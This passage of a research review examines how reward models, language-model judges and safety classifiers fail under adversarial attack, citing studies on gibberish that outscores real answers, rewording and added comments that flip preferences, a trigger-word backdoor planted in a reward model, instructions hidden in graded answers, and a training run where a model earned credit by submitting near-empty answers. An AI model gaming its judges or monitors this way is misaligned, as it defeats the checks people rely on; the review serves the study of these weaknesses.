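Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard (2022), in *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness*, found a similar pattern with a ResNet18 student. On CIFAR-10, the student's robust accuracy was 46.99% with no teacher, 44.63% with an ordinary teacher and 47.66% with a robust one. The robust teacher helped more on CIFAR-100, where it raised robust accuracy from 19.67% to 24.61%. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) likewise interprets recent research as showing that adversarial training produces robustness and distillation transfers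 it efficiently.

A more robust teacher can even produce a less robust student. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2025) trained ResNet18 students on CIFAR-10 using distillation under attack. The last column gives the share of adversarial examples made for the student that also fooled the teacher.

| Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Attacks effective on both |
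|---|---|---|
| 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

The least robust teacher produced the most robust student. A mismatch in size doesn't explain this, because the teacher with 64.20% was a much larger network than the one with 63.38%, yet its student did better. The two teachers that produced weak students were the ones that kept giving the correct label a probability near 1 on images altered to fool the student. Lee and Chung tested the role of this confidence by mixing correct labels into the outputs of a good teacher. The more they mixed in, the more the student's predictions under attack varied with the training data, and the more its robustness declined late in training.

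Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, proposed a mechanism in which small networks cannot represent the robust features that would identify some images, while a large teacher may recognise those images with confidence. They trained 60 ResNet18 networks using six robust training methods, and all 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet.

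With two categories, training adjusts the student's output in proportion to the difference between its probability for the correct label and the teacher's. Suppose the student cannot recognise an image and gives the correct label 50%. If the teacher also gives it 50%, the difference is zero and the image causes no adjustment. If the teacher gives it 99%, the difference is 0.49, and training keeps adjusting the student until its output matches the teacher's. Because the student has no robust feature to use, it memorises random details of the image, and an attacker can later exploit its sensitivity to them.

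Lee and Chung studied a student that is a simplified two-layer network and by construction cannot detect one of two robust features. They proved that the student's error under attack approaches zero if the teacher is uncertain about images with that feature, but is at least about one half if the teacher is confident about them, even on images whose feature the student can detect.

They also compared two real teachers across five distillation methods. Students of the teacher that was nearly certain about the difficult images had an average robust accuracy of 40.68%, while students of the uncertain teacher averaged 50.59%. The two teachers may have differed in other ways, so the experiment that changed a single teacher's outputs is better evidence about the effect of certainty. All these students trained under attack, but the results fit Goldblum and colleagues' results on ordinary images.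 In both settings, a teacher that is nearly always certain has much the same effect as ordinary labels.

### Other properties that pass to the student

Distillation can also pass on a teacher's insensitivity to more visible changes. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher on images with randomly altered colours. This teacher gave the same answer before and after recolouring 92.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a student trained without a teacher. A distilled student reached 82.1%, closing about half the gap, although it was never trained on recoloured images. The gain was much smaller when the teacher had no colour training.

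The same study found that students pick up some of a teacher's weaknesses. Adversarial examples that fooled a ResNet50 teacher also fooled an independently trained ResNet18 44.2% of the time and distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. In a similar pair of networks, attacks made for an unrelated network fooled distilled students and independently trained ones about equally often, so distillation had not made students easier to fool in general. The increase from distillation was small compared with the weaknesses the networks already shared, and it disappeared when the teacher was a vision transformer, a very different kind of network from the student.

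*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) tests copying directly. The researchers trained a small language model on text in which "tha" replaced every "the", then used it as a teacher, and its students learned the error. This result and Wallace's digit experiment, in which a new model learned from another model's mistakes, both show that students learn whatever pattern their teacher's answers contain. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that distillation makes two language models share more vulnerabilities.

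### When the teacher is a person

The experiments on mixing in ordinary labels include human teachers, because people supplied CIFAR-10's labels. Those people were far more robust than the ResNet18 teacher at judging slightly altered photographs. Yet the student became less robust when its training gave more weight to their labels and less to the network's answers. A person's robustness therefore does not pass to the student through a single label per image. This supports Christiano's reply on LessWrong, which predicted that a model distilled from human judgements would still be vulnerable.

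Human and network teachers differ in several ways that affect what a student can learn:

| | Network teacher | Human teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to each item | A probability for every category | Usually one label or choice |
| Answers to altered items | Cheap to compute | Someone has to judge each one |
| Gradients | Available to a developer who has the network's weights | None |
| Student's starting point in these studies | Usually random weights | For a reward model, usually a pretrained language model |

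Developers can make human answers less coarse by asking many people about each item. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 51 per image, and trained classifiers on the proportion of people who chose each category. Average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images rose from 83.5% to 84.5%, and the classifiers became significantly more resistant to attack. This suggests that the spread of people's answers, like a robust network's output probabilities, contains information that a single label leaves out.

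The method is less useful when disagreement is rare. People disagree about CIFAR-10 images partly because the pictures are tiny and blurred. Peterson and colleagues chose them for that reason, since errors on sharper photographs are too rare to give a useful signal without many more judgements. A careful person looking at a clear photograph is almost always certain and correct, like the teachers whose students did badly. Raters disagree much more about chatbot answers, so a reward model could learn more from their disagreement. But if only one person compares each pair, the data can't distinguish a 60–40 split from unanimity.

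Developers cannot get gradients from people, but for images they can use adversarial training instead, which assumes that changes too small to notice don't change a person's verdict. No equally simple rule exists for text. Adding "not" to an answer can make a true statement false, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its quality unchanged. To train a reward model adversarially, developers therefore need a way to tell which edits should change the verdict.

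Among image models, overall similarity to human behaviour is a weak predictor of adversarial robustness. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 image models on 106 benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to biological vision. Average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% of the variation in robust accuracy under the weakest attack, and had no statistically significant relationship with it under stronger ones. On many individual tests of behaviour, the more human-like models were less robust under the stronger attacks. A preference for shape over texture predicted robustness much better. The models differed in many other ways, so these correlations do not show how making a particular model more human-like would affect its robustness.

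A student that has already been through ordinary pretraining can still become robust. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer to match a robust teacher's answers and gradients. Its robust accuracy under small input changes rose from 24.6% to 50.4%, while its ordinary accuracy barely moved, from 77.6% to 77.7%. However, a human teacher could not provide the gradients that this student was trained to match.

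A reward model trained only on human preferences can keep tendencies from its pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on language models from the Llama or Gemma families. They describe a pair that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. They found the same difference in the underlying language models. When they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference persisted across several sources and amounts of preference data.

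These are differences in values rather than adversarial examples, but they show how much human choices can leave undetermined. A reward model could acquire a weakness in the same way, from patterns the language model learned before it saw any rater's choice. Pretraining could also help, because a network trained on a great deal of text may already detect the cues people use and have less need for fragile substitutes.

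## Are today's reward models and language-model judges fooled by things people would reject?

Researchers have found inputs that mislead image-quality predictors, reward models and language-model judges. Such an input reveals a weakness that people don't share only if the judge agrees with people on ordinary inputs and the alteration changes the judge's verdict but not theirs. Most studies measure the judge's verdict and assume the human one. This is safe for a blank answer, which any teacher would mark wrong, but less safe when an attack rewords an answer, because the new wording may be worse.

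### Predictors of image quality

A no-reference image-quality model takes a single picture and predicts how people would rate its quality. Engineers use these models to evaluate and tune image-processing software. Attacks on them are hard to test fairly because visible noise makes a photograph worse, even when it doesn't change what the photograph shows, so a model that lowers its rating may be right.

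Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Attacks of No-Reference Image Quality Models with Human-in-the-Loop*, dealt with this problem by showing the altered pictures to people. They started with 12 images that had ordinary damage such as blur, noise or compression. They attacked four predictors, using four measures to keep the changes hard to see, and made 32 altered versions of each image for every combination of predictor and measure. Fifteen viewers saw an original and an altered version for one second each, with a grey screen in between, and said whether the two looked different.

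The researchers kept a version only if viewers failed to tell it from the original 75% of the time. From those, they chose the version that changed the predicted quality most, giving 192 pictures. Nearly all pixel changes were smaller than 4 steps out of 255.

They measured the damage by comparing each predictor's ranking of the original and altered pictures with the human ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The ranges in the last column cover the four measures of visible change.

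| Predictor | Training | Correlation before the attack | Correlation after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | Hand-designed image statistics, fitted to one collection of human ratings | 0.92 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| CORNIA | Learned image patterns, fitted to one collection of human ratings | 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Ma19 | Deep network, trained without human ratings | about 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
| UNIQUE | Deep network, trained on six collections of human ratings | 0.93 | −0.18 to −0.10 |

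This study comes close to meeting all three conditions. The predictors agreed well with people on ordinary pictures, and small changes ruined that agreement. The viewers did not rate the quality of the altered pictures, but people who cannot tell two pictures apart have no basis for rating them differently. The main limits are the small number of starting images and the short viewing time. A person comparing the pictures side by side might notice more.

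Ma19 used no human ratings and was about as fragile as BRISQUE and CORNIA, so the ratings do not seem to cause the weakness. UNIQUE learned from the most ratings, and its predictions moved furthest. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its many adjustable weights let it overfit the existing collections.

Pictures made to fool one predictor rarely fooled another. In 43 of 48 such tests, the correlation with human ratings stayed above 0.8. The theory of non-robust features predicts shared weaknesses mainly among models that learn similar things in similar ways, and these four were built very differently. A developer could therefore catch many of these pictures by checking them with a different kind of predictor, but an attacker who knew about both predictors could target both.

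### Reward models

Researchers can't limit attacks on text to changes too small to see, so they have used answers that are obviously worthless or changes that are supposed to preserve the meaning.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a top-ranked reward model, gave optimised gibberish an average score of up to +43.78, compared with +17.48 for GPT-5's answers and −3.42 for random text. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 26.3-point gap between the gibberish and GPT-5's answers implies that a person would choose the GPT-5 answer about four times in a trillion.

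This reward model scored random text far below real answers, so it does reject most nonsense. It gives high scores only to particular kinds of nonsense that optimisation can find, and the lack of gibberish in its training can't alone explain them. A developer who tested the model with random text would see low scores and might wrongly conclude that it was safe. Random disturbances were just as misleading a test of the student in the earlier worked example.

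The researchers assumed that people would reject the gibberish, and few readers would disagree. The same assumption needs more support when the altered answer still makes sense.

In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich tested the same Skywork model and three others on 2,312 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH dataset, where people had chosen the less harmful answer. For each model, they used only the pairs it initially ranked as people had. In one test, they told GPT-4o to reword both answers without changing the meaning. In another, they added a comment to each answer, casting doubt on the better one and vouching for the worse one. The last two columns show how often each change reversed the model's preference.

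| Reward model | Initial agreement with people | Reversed by rewording | Reversed by added comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned-Reward-7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |

The researchers made repeated attempts on each pair and counted a reversal if any attempt worked. These rates therefore show what an attacker could achieve, not how often ordinary rewording causes a reversal.

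The first condition is only partly met. Guessing would match the human choice 50% of the time, and Beaver-7B did little better. The choices of the models that agreed least with people were also the easiest to reverse, which suggests that some of the reversed choices were close to guesses. But even the model that agreed most with people reversed more than a quarter of its correct choices under each kind of change.

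The researchers ran the same tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both Skywork models initially preferred the supposedly better answer in only 28.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Answers were classed as worse based on an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers, so it is unclear whether people would have ranked them the same way. The reversals on this dataset, which reached 99.4% for Beaver-7B, are therefore little evidence of introduced weaknesses.

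The study also assumed that the changes would not affect people's preferences, but one of its examples makes this doubtful. The original answer responds calmly to someone who drinks to feel better, while the reworded version begins with "Wow" and calls alcohol the person's "go-to". A reader could reasonably find the second version less suitable. Readers might also trust an answer less if it ended with a warning that it was unreliable. Finding out how many of the reversals are real errors would require showing the altered pairs to people.

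Poisoned-Reward-7B had a further weakness, which other researchers had planted by corrupting 10% of its training examples. Whenever a particular word appeared in the prompt, the model reversed 92.5% of its correct preferences. This weakness came from false verdicts in the training data, which the model had learned accurately.

The ETH Zürich team attributed the reversals to non-robust features and looked for them with sparse autoencoders, the tool that Gorton and Lewis had used on image classifiers. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a detector using these features distinguished successfully reworded pairs from the originals with 94.6% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for one using the network's raw activity. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, so the detector had probably learned GPT-4o's style to some extent.

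Attempts to correct the scores worked less well for rewording than for added comments. A learned correction restored 81.3% of the preferences that added comments had reversed, but only 20.5% of those that rewording had reversed. On Poisoned-Reward-7B, the researchers also suppressed the 200 features that the altered inputs had activated most. This restored 35.4% of the reworded pairs, while suppressing 200 random features restored 34.8%. The chosen features therefore explain little of the sensitivity to rewording. For added comments, suppressing the chosen features restored 50.4% of pairs, compared with 27.0% for random ones.

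Reward models can also respond too little to a change. According to *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that reward models often fail to adjust their scores properly when a change to the prompt alters its meaning. Together, the two failures suggest that a reward model can follow the wording of a text more closely than its meaning.

### Why a prompted judge is a looser imitation

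After training on tens of thousands of comparisons, a reward model approximates the judgements of its raters, at least on answers like the ones they saw.

A language-model judge that works from a prompt has no such training. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function with two inputs, the material to evaluate and a context that may include instructions, criteria and a few worked examples. Its weights stay fixed, so if its verdicts differ from those of the people it replaces, they will continue to differ unless a developer notices and edits the prompt. Its standard for a good answer comes from its general training and from whoever wrote the instructions.

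The wording of the instructions is therefore unusually important. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which small edits to a judge's grading criteria lowered its accuracy by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. A developer who checked only the benchmark and the text of the criteria would have missed the problem, because the judge still performed well on the benchmark used to validate the criteria, and independent evaluators rated the edited criteria as better written than the originals.

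A prompted judge also sometimes follows instructions written in the answer it is evaluating, a weakness that a human grader would rarely share. If a pupil's essay contains an instruction to award full marks, a teacher will ignore it or mark the essay down. The weakness comes from using a model trained to follow written instructions to judge text that may contain them, rather than from copying human graders.

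Some judges fall between the two types because developers take a general language model and train it further on verdicts. These verdicts may come from another model instead of people, in which case the judge learns to imitate a model that was itself trained to imitate human judgement.

### Near-empty answers marked correct

The clearest failures of language-model judges involve responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, came across this failure when a training run collapsed. They were training a model to solve problems, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Instead of solutions, the model began submitting a few words of introduction, which the judge kept marking correct.

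The researchers then tested ten near-empty answers on a range of judges. Some contained no words, and the others only announced that a solution would follow. The judge saw each question with a correct reference answer and the submitted answer, and had to say whether the submission matched the reference. The questions came from five collections, three of them mathematical.

To check ordinary performance, the researchers graded 500 real answers themselves and compared their verdicts with each judge's. The table gives this agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The worst case is the highest error rate for any one near-empty answer on a single collection.

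| Judge | Agreement with people on real answers | Near-empty answers marked correct, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | not reported | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | not reported | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
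| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Nobody asked people to grade the near-empty answers, but a person with the correct answer in front of them would almost certainly reject them. For the judges whose agreement with people the researchers measured, accepting such answers is strong evidence of an introduced weakness.

The table also shows that a judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers is a poor guide to its robustness. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet it accepted near-empty answers about five times as often. GPT-4o and Master-RM-7B agreed with people equally well but had very different error rates.

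When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reference answer and the submission to compare, Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate fell from 87.6% to zero on a set of school arithmetic problems and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder mathematics. With the question included, the judge may have been checking whether the reference answered it, which the reference always did, instead of checking the submission. On the two sets of general reasoning questions, the rate fell from 51.4% to 4.9% on one but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on the other. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question for mathematics, but warn that judging general reasoning often requires it.

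Asking a judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably help. Qwen2.5-72B's overall error rate fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### The retraining remedy

Multi-sub RM and Master-RM-7B are both versions of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training as judges. Su and colleagues distilled Multi-sub RM from Qwen2.5-72B by training it on 160,000 of the larger model's verdicts. Qwen2.5-72B accepted near-empty answers 66.8% of the time, but Multi-sub RM accepted them only 1.1% of the time. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B without the extra training was 12.6%.

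A plausible reason is that the training data consisted of real attempts at problems, which the teacher mostly judged correctly. The student could learn the teacher's mistakes on near-empty answers only from examples of such answers, and the data probably contained few.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining errors. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions from the same data. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restated the task, and labelled it incorrect. They added these examples to the original 160,000 and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set to produce Master-RM-7B. None of the ten near-empty answers used in the tests appeared in the new examples.

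The average error rate fell from 1.1% to 0.1%, and the worst-case rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with people barely changed, so the judge had not simply become more likely to reject responses. A larger version built on Qwen2.5-32B had an average error rate of 0.8%.

The two 7B judges differ only in the added examples, so comparing them shows the effect of those examples. Training on ordinary verdicts had already removed most of the errors, and the added examples removed most of the rest. But the test answers resembled the added examples in being empty or introductory, so the results do not show that the judge would resist a different kind of attack. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases that appear at the end of a solution, such as those that signal self-checking.

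The remedy works here because the right label is obvious, so a developer can mark thousands of unfinished answers as wrong without consulting anyone. Reworded answers are harder to label because someone has to decide whether each new version is still as good as the old one.

### Doctored answers

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest of these tests, reported in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*. They tried 15 attacks on judges across eight tasks, including translation, summarising, programming and mathematics. For each of about 2,000 items, they generated a deliberately poor answer, and people confirmed that it had the intended faults. The attacks then altered the poor answer to try to win a better verdict. Some judges scored one answer at a time, and others chose between the poor answer and a good reference answer.

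The highest success rates in the study come from the single scores, where the strongest attack succeeded 94.55% of the time against four judges on translation. These rates need care because an attack can count as a success without raising the judge's score. Li and colleagues took the change in the judge's score, subtracted the change in an automatic measure of the answer's quality, and counted any result above zero as a success. Suppose a judge gives an answer 3 out of 10 both before and after an attack, while the automatic measure falls from 0.50 to 0.48 because of the added text. The adjusted change is 0 − (−0.02) = 0.02, so the attack counts as a success.

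The automatic measures do drift in this way. For computer code, the researchers compared their measure with human auditors' opinions. The measure agreed with the auditors on only 77.0% of the 113 pairs where the main code was intact and the auditors saw no change in how well it worked. The average adjusted rise is therefore more informative than the success rate. The table shows both for four judges, averaged over seven attacks.

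| Judge | Attacks counted as successful | Average adjusted rise, in points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-13B | 62.3% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | below 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | 2.6 |

Attacks on GPT-5, the newest proprietary judge in the study, often counted as successful but changed its scores little on average. The results may not hold for stronger models released since.

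Choices between two answers give a cleaner measure, because the judge errs only if it fails to prefer the good reference. Under the strongest attack, judges made this error 51.06% of the time on translation, though that includes mistakes they would have made without an attack. A judge that picked at random would err half the time, so the attack left the comparison almost useless.

Judges made fewer errors on tasks with clear right answers. Averaged over three attacks and four judges, the error rate was 74.0% for summaries of computer code and 69.6% for summaries of text, but only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual recall. The assumption that people would reject the altered answers is also weakest for summaries, since readers disagree about what makes a good one. Li and colleagues had people check the original poor answers, but nobody compared the altered answers with the references.

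The judge's instructions made as much difference as the choice of model. Under one attack, Mistral-7B chose the wrong translation 37.50% of the time with a plain prompt and 96.25% with a more detailed one. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 6.67% to 73.33% when the researchers switched from the plain prompt to one from Google. No prompt was best for every judge, as one might expect if instructions shape a judge much as human verdicts shape a reward model.

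Defences that reduced attacks also disrupted the judging of honest answers. Without a defence, attacks on single translation scores succeeded about 60% of the time. The most effective defence split the text into different units before the judge read it. This cut attack success to 16.79%, but preserved only 29.67% of the judge's normal behaviour on honest answers. Using a second language model to screen answers for tampering cut attack success to 27.33%, but also blocked a third of the honest answers. Three defences that only added markers or warnings to the judge's prompt did not help.

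Al Masoud and colleagues searched 863 works in this literature and selected 45 for review. Nine of the 45 describe attacks that target or use a judge, and most of those nine measure success by the judge's own output, such as a higher score. Ding and colleagues' work on grading criteria is an exception because it compares the judge's verdicts with human preferences.

The survey reports large differences between models. In one study, by Maloyan and Namiot, attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on average against open models and 27% to 44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. In another, a safety judge called ShieldLM flagged 71.9% of harmful texts, but only 3.5% after a superficial change that left them readable. Raina and colleagues found that judges that give a single score were easier to fool than judges that compare two answers, which agrees with Li and colleagues' results.

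### Safety judges compared with people

Developers test a chatbot's safety by trying to get harmful replies from it and using a language-model judge to count them. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers from the Technical University of Munich, Mila and the Université de Montréal checked the judges' verdicts against human labels.

The researchers tested four chatbots from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 100 harmful requests presented in five ways, from asking directly to elaborate attacks. They labelled 2,370 of the 6,642 replies themselves and hired people to label the rest. The scale ran from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them 95% of the time on whether a reply was harmful.

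They then tested four judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3) on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, the judges were only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. A different threshold would not have helped much. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

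The study's strength is its comparison with human labels, but its selection of replies makes the judges look worse than they would in general use. People labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed outright refusals, which judges usually get right, and kept harmless replies that a model had already misclassified. The labellers also rated whether the chatbot was trying to comply, even if its information was wrong, so a judge with a narrower definition of harm could disagree with them without being fooled.

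The study also lacks pairs of original and altered inputs, so we cannot tell whether an attack caused each error. Some errors clearly had another cause, since the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to direct requests, which involved no attack. That accuracy on unaltered inputs is too low to meet the first condition, at least for replies of this kind.

Even so, safety tests count flagged replies, so errors among them distort the results. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful, or about 22%. Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. An attack that tries each request 1,000 times then has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm for each request, even if the chatbot never says anything harmful. One attack in the study tried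 each request up to 10,000 times. In the researchers' main example, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

Human ratings of how harmful the replies were stayed roughly flat as optimisation of the attacks continued, which suggests that some of the optimisation went into satisfying the measure instead of breaking the chatbot's safeguards.

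Consulting several judges did not solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people. When three of the four were wrong about a reply, the accuracy of the fourth fell as low as 17%. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Maloyan and Namiot had more success with a committee of seven judges with different architectures, which reduced the success rate of attacks to between 10% and 19%. The two results are compatible because an attack tuned to one judge may fail on the others, which can then outvote it, but voting cannot correct an error that most of the judges share.

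## Do larger models or special training remove the weaknesses?

A large enough learned judge might judge as people do, because more capable models make fewer mistakes on most tasks. A model that can reliably recognise a good argument has less need to rely on surface features such as semicolons. But training still rewards only agreement with people on ordinary inputs, so a larger model may instead get better at finding fragile patterns.

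### Model size

*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, published in 2024 by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, was an early test of this idea. The researchers trained language models of different sizes to classify texts, for example as spam or ordinary email. An attacker could add ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text. Spam with a few odd words at the end is still spam, so a person's verdict should not change. Among models trained only on ordinary texts, larger ones were slightly more robust on average, but chance differences between training runs sometimes mattered more than a tenfold difference in size. With adversarial training, larger models learned to resist the attack in fewer rounds and ended up more robust.

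*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the published version of this work, tested models with up to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and added tasks based on human comparisons of chatbot answers. For models without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. In a second family, larger models seemed harder to fool when judging which answer was less harmful, but size had no clear benefit when they judged which was more helpful.

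Adversarial training had a much larger effect. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall.

An attacker can also use more computation. For the spam task, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the amount the defender had used for adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the slope was below 1 for every model size. If the slope were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much computation would force the attacker to use only twice as much. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, so defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues.

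A later paper, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), compared three sizes of one language model and also found that size helped more against some kinds of attack than others. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested four attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, including the 8B model that had given high scores to gibberish. Three of the attacks made up to 512 edits to a worse answer and succeeded if it outscored the better one. The fourth added an unrelated sentence to a good answer and succeeded if the answer's score rose.

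| Model size | Spelling and word-order edits | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible replacement words | Unrelated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 86.0% | 86.3% | 95.0% | 0.46% |
| 3B | 57.3% | 68.3% | 89.7% | 0.56% |
| 8B | 84.0% | 88.0% | 93.7% | 2.01% |

The middle-sized model was the hardest to fool with edits, and the largest was the most likely to reward an unrelated sentence. All three were trained on 26 million comparisons, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain these results.

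Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied how the robust accuracy of image classifiers grows with model size, data and computation, and predicted that it would level off below 100%. They also tested people on attacked images that had fooled their best classifier. They estimated that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. A classifier's errors on such images are not introduced weaknesses, since people do not see the original object either. Robust accuracy therefore somewhat overstates the gap between classifiers and people, though the best classifiers at the time were still well below the predicted limit.

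### Great skill and simple mistakes

A highly skilled program can still make simple mistakes. KataGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but in 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to exploit it. The opponent did not play Go well by normal standards, yet it won nearly all its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength by leading it into serious blunders. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

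KataGo's blunders show that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to a strategy that a competent player could see through. They are not evidence that imitation introduces weaknesses, because KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to defend KataGo against attack: training on positions constructed to show the weakness, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Some of the defended programs resisted the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same strategy.

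Language models also make mistakes on tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions about text and pictures, arranged in groups of four close variants. It measured how often a model was right on a single try, and estimated its chance of answering all four variants correctly on four tries each.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
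|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly at random, it would get all 16 tries right only about 70% of the time (0.978 to the power of 16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. These errors are more useful to an attacker, who can find such an input once and reuse it.

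The best models were more accurate than the individual people in the study, who correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each group. But the types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The comparison is rough, because the human figures cover all 315 candidate questions, while the model figures cover only the 136 that remained after screening. Kelly and colleagues had also chosen every candidate because at least one model had failed it, which may exaggerate the models' weak spots. Nobody designed the questions to attack a particular model, but the results suggest that a judge could be more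 accurate than its raters overall and still have introduced weaknesses.

### Longer reasoning

Many recent models can reason at length before answering, which gives them a chance to detect a trick. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic with misleading text inserted into the prompt, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer.

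Longer reasoning also made o1-preview harder for people to fool. Forty testers tried to make it break content rules at five levels of reasoning. On average they needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest.

More reasoning did not reliably help when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, and the extra reasoning did not settle what the rule should have been. Reasoning should therefore help a judge more when it checks an answer against a reference solution than when it decides which of two summaries is better. But even with a reference solution, o1 still accepted some near-empty answers.

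Other studies have found further limits:

- **Visible reasoning:** Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also protects smaller open models, but makes them less robust if attackers can see the reasoning.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps less robust models only when the parts of the attacked input are close enough to their training data.
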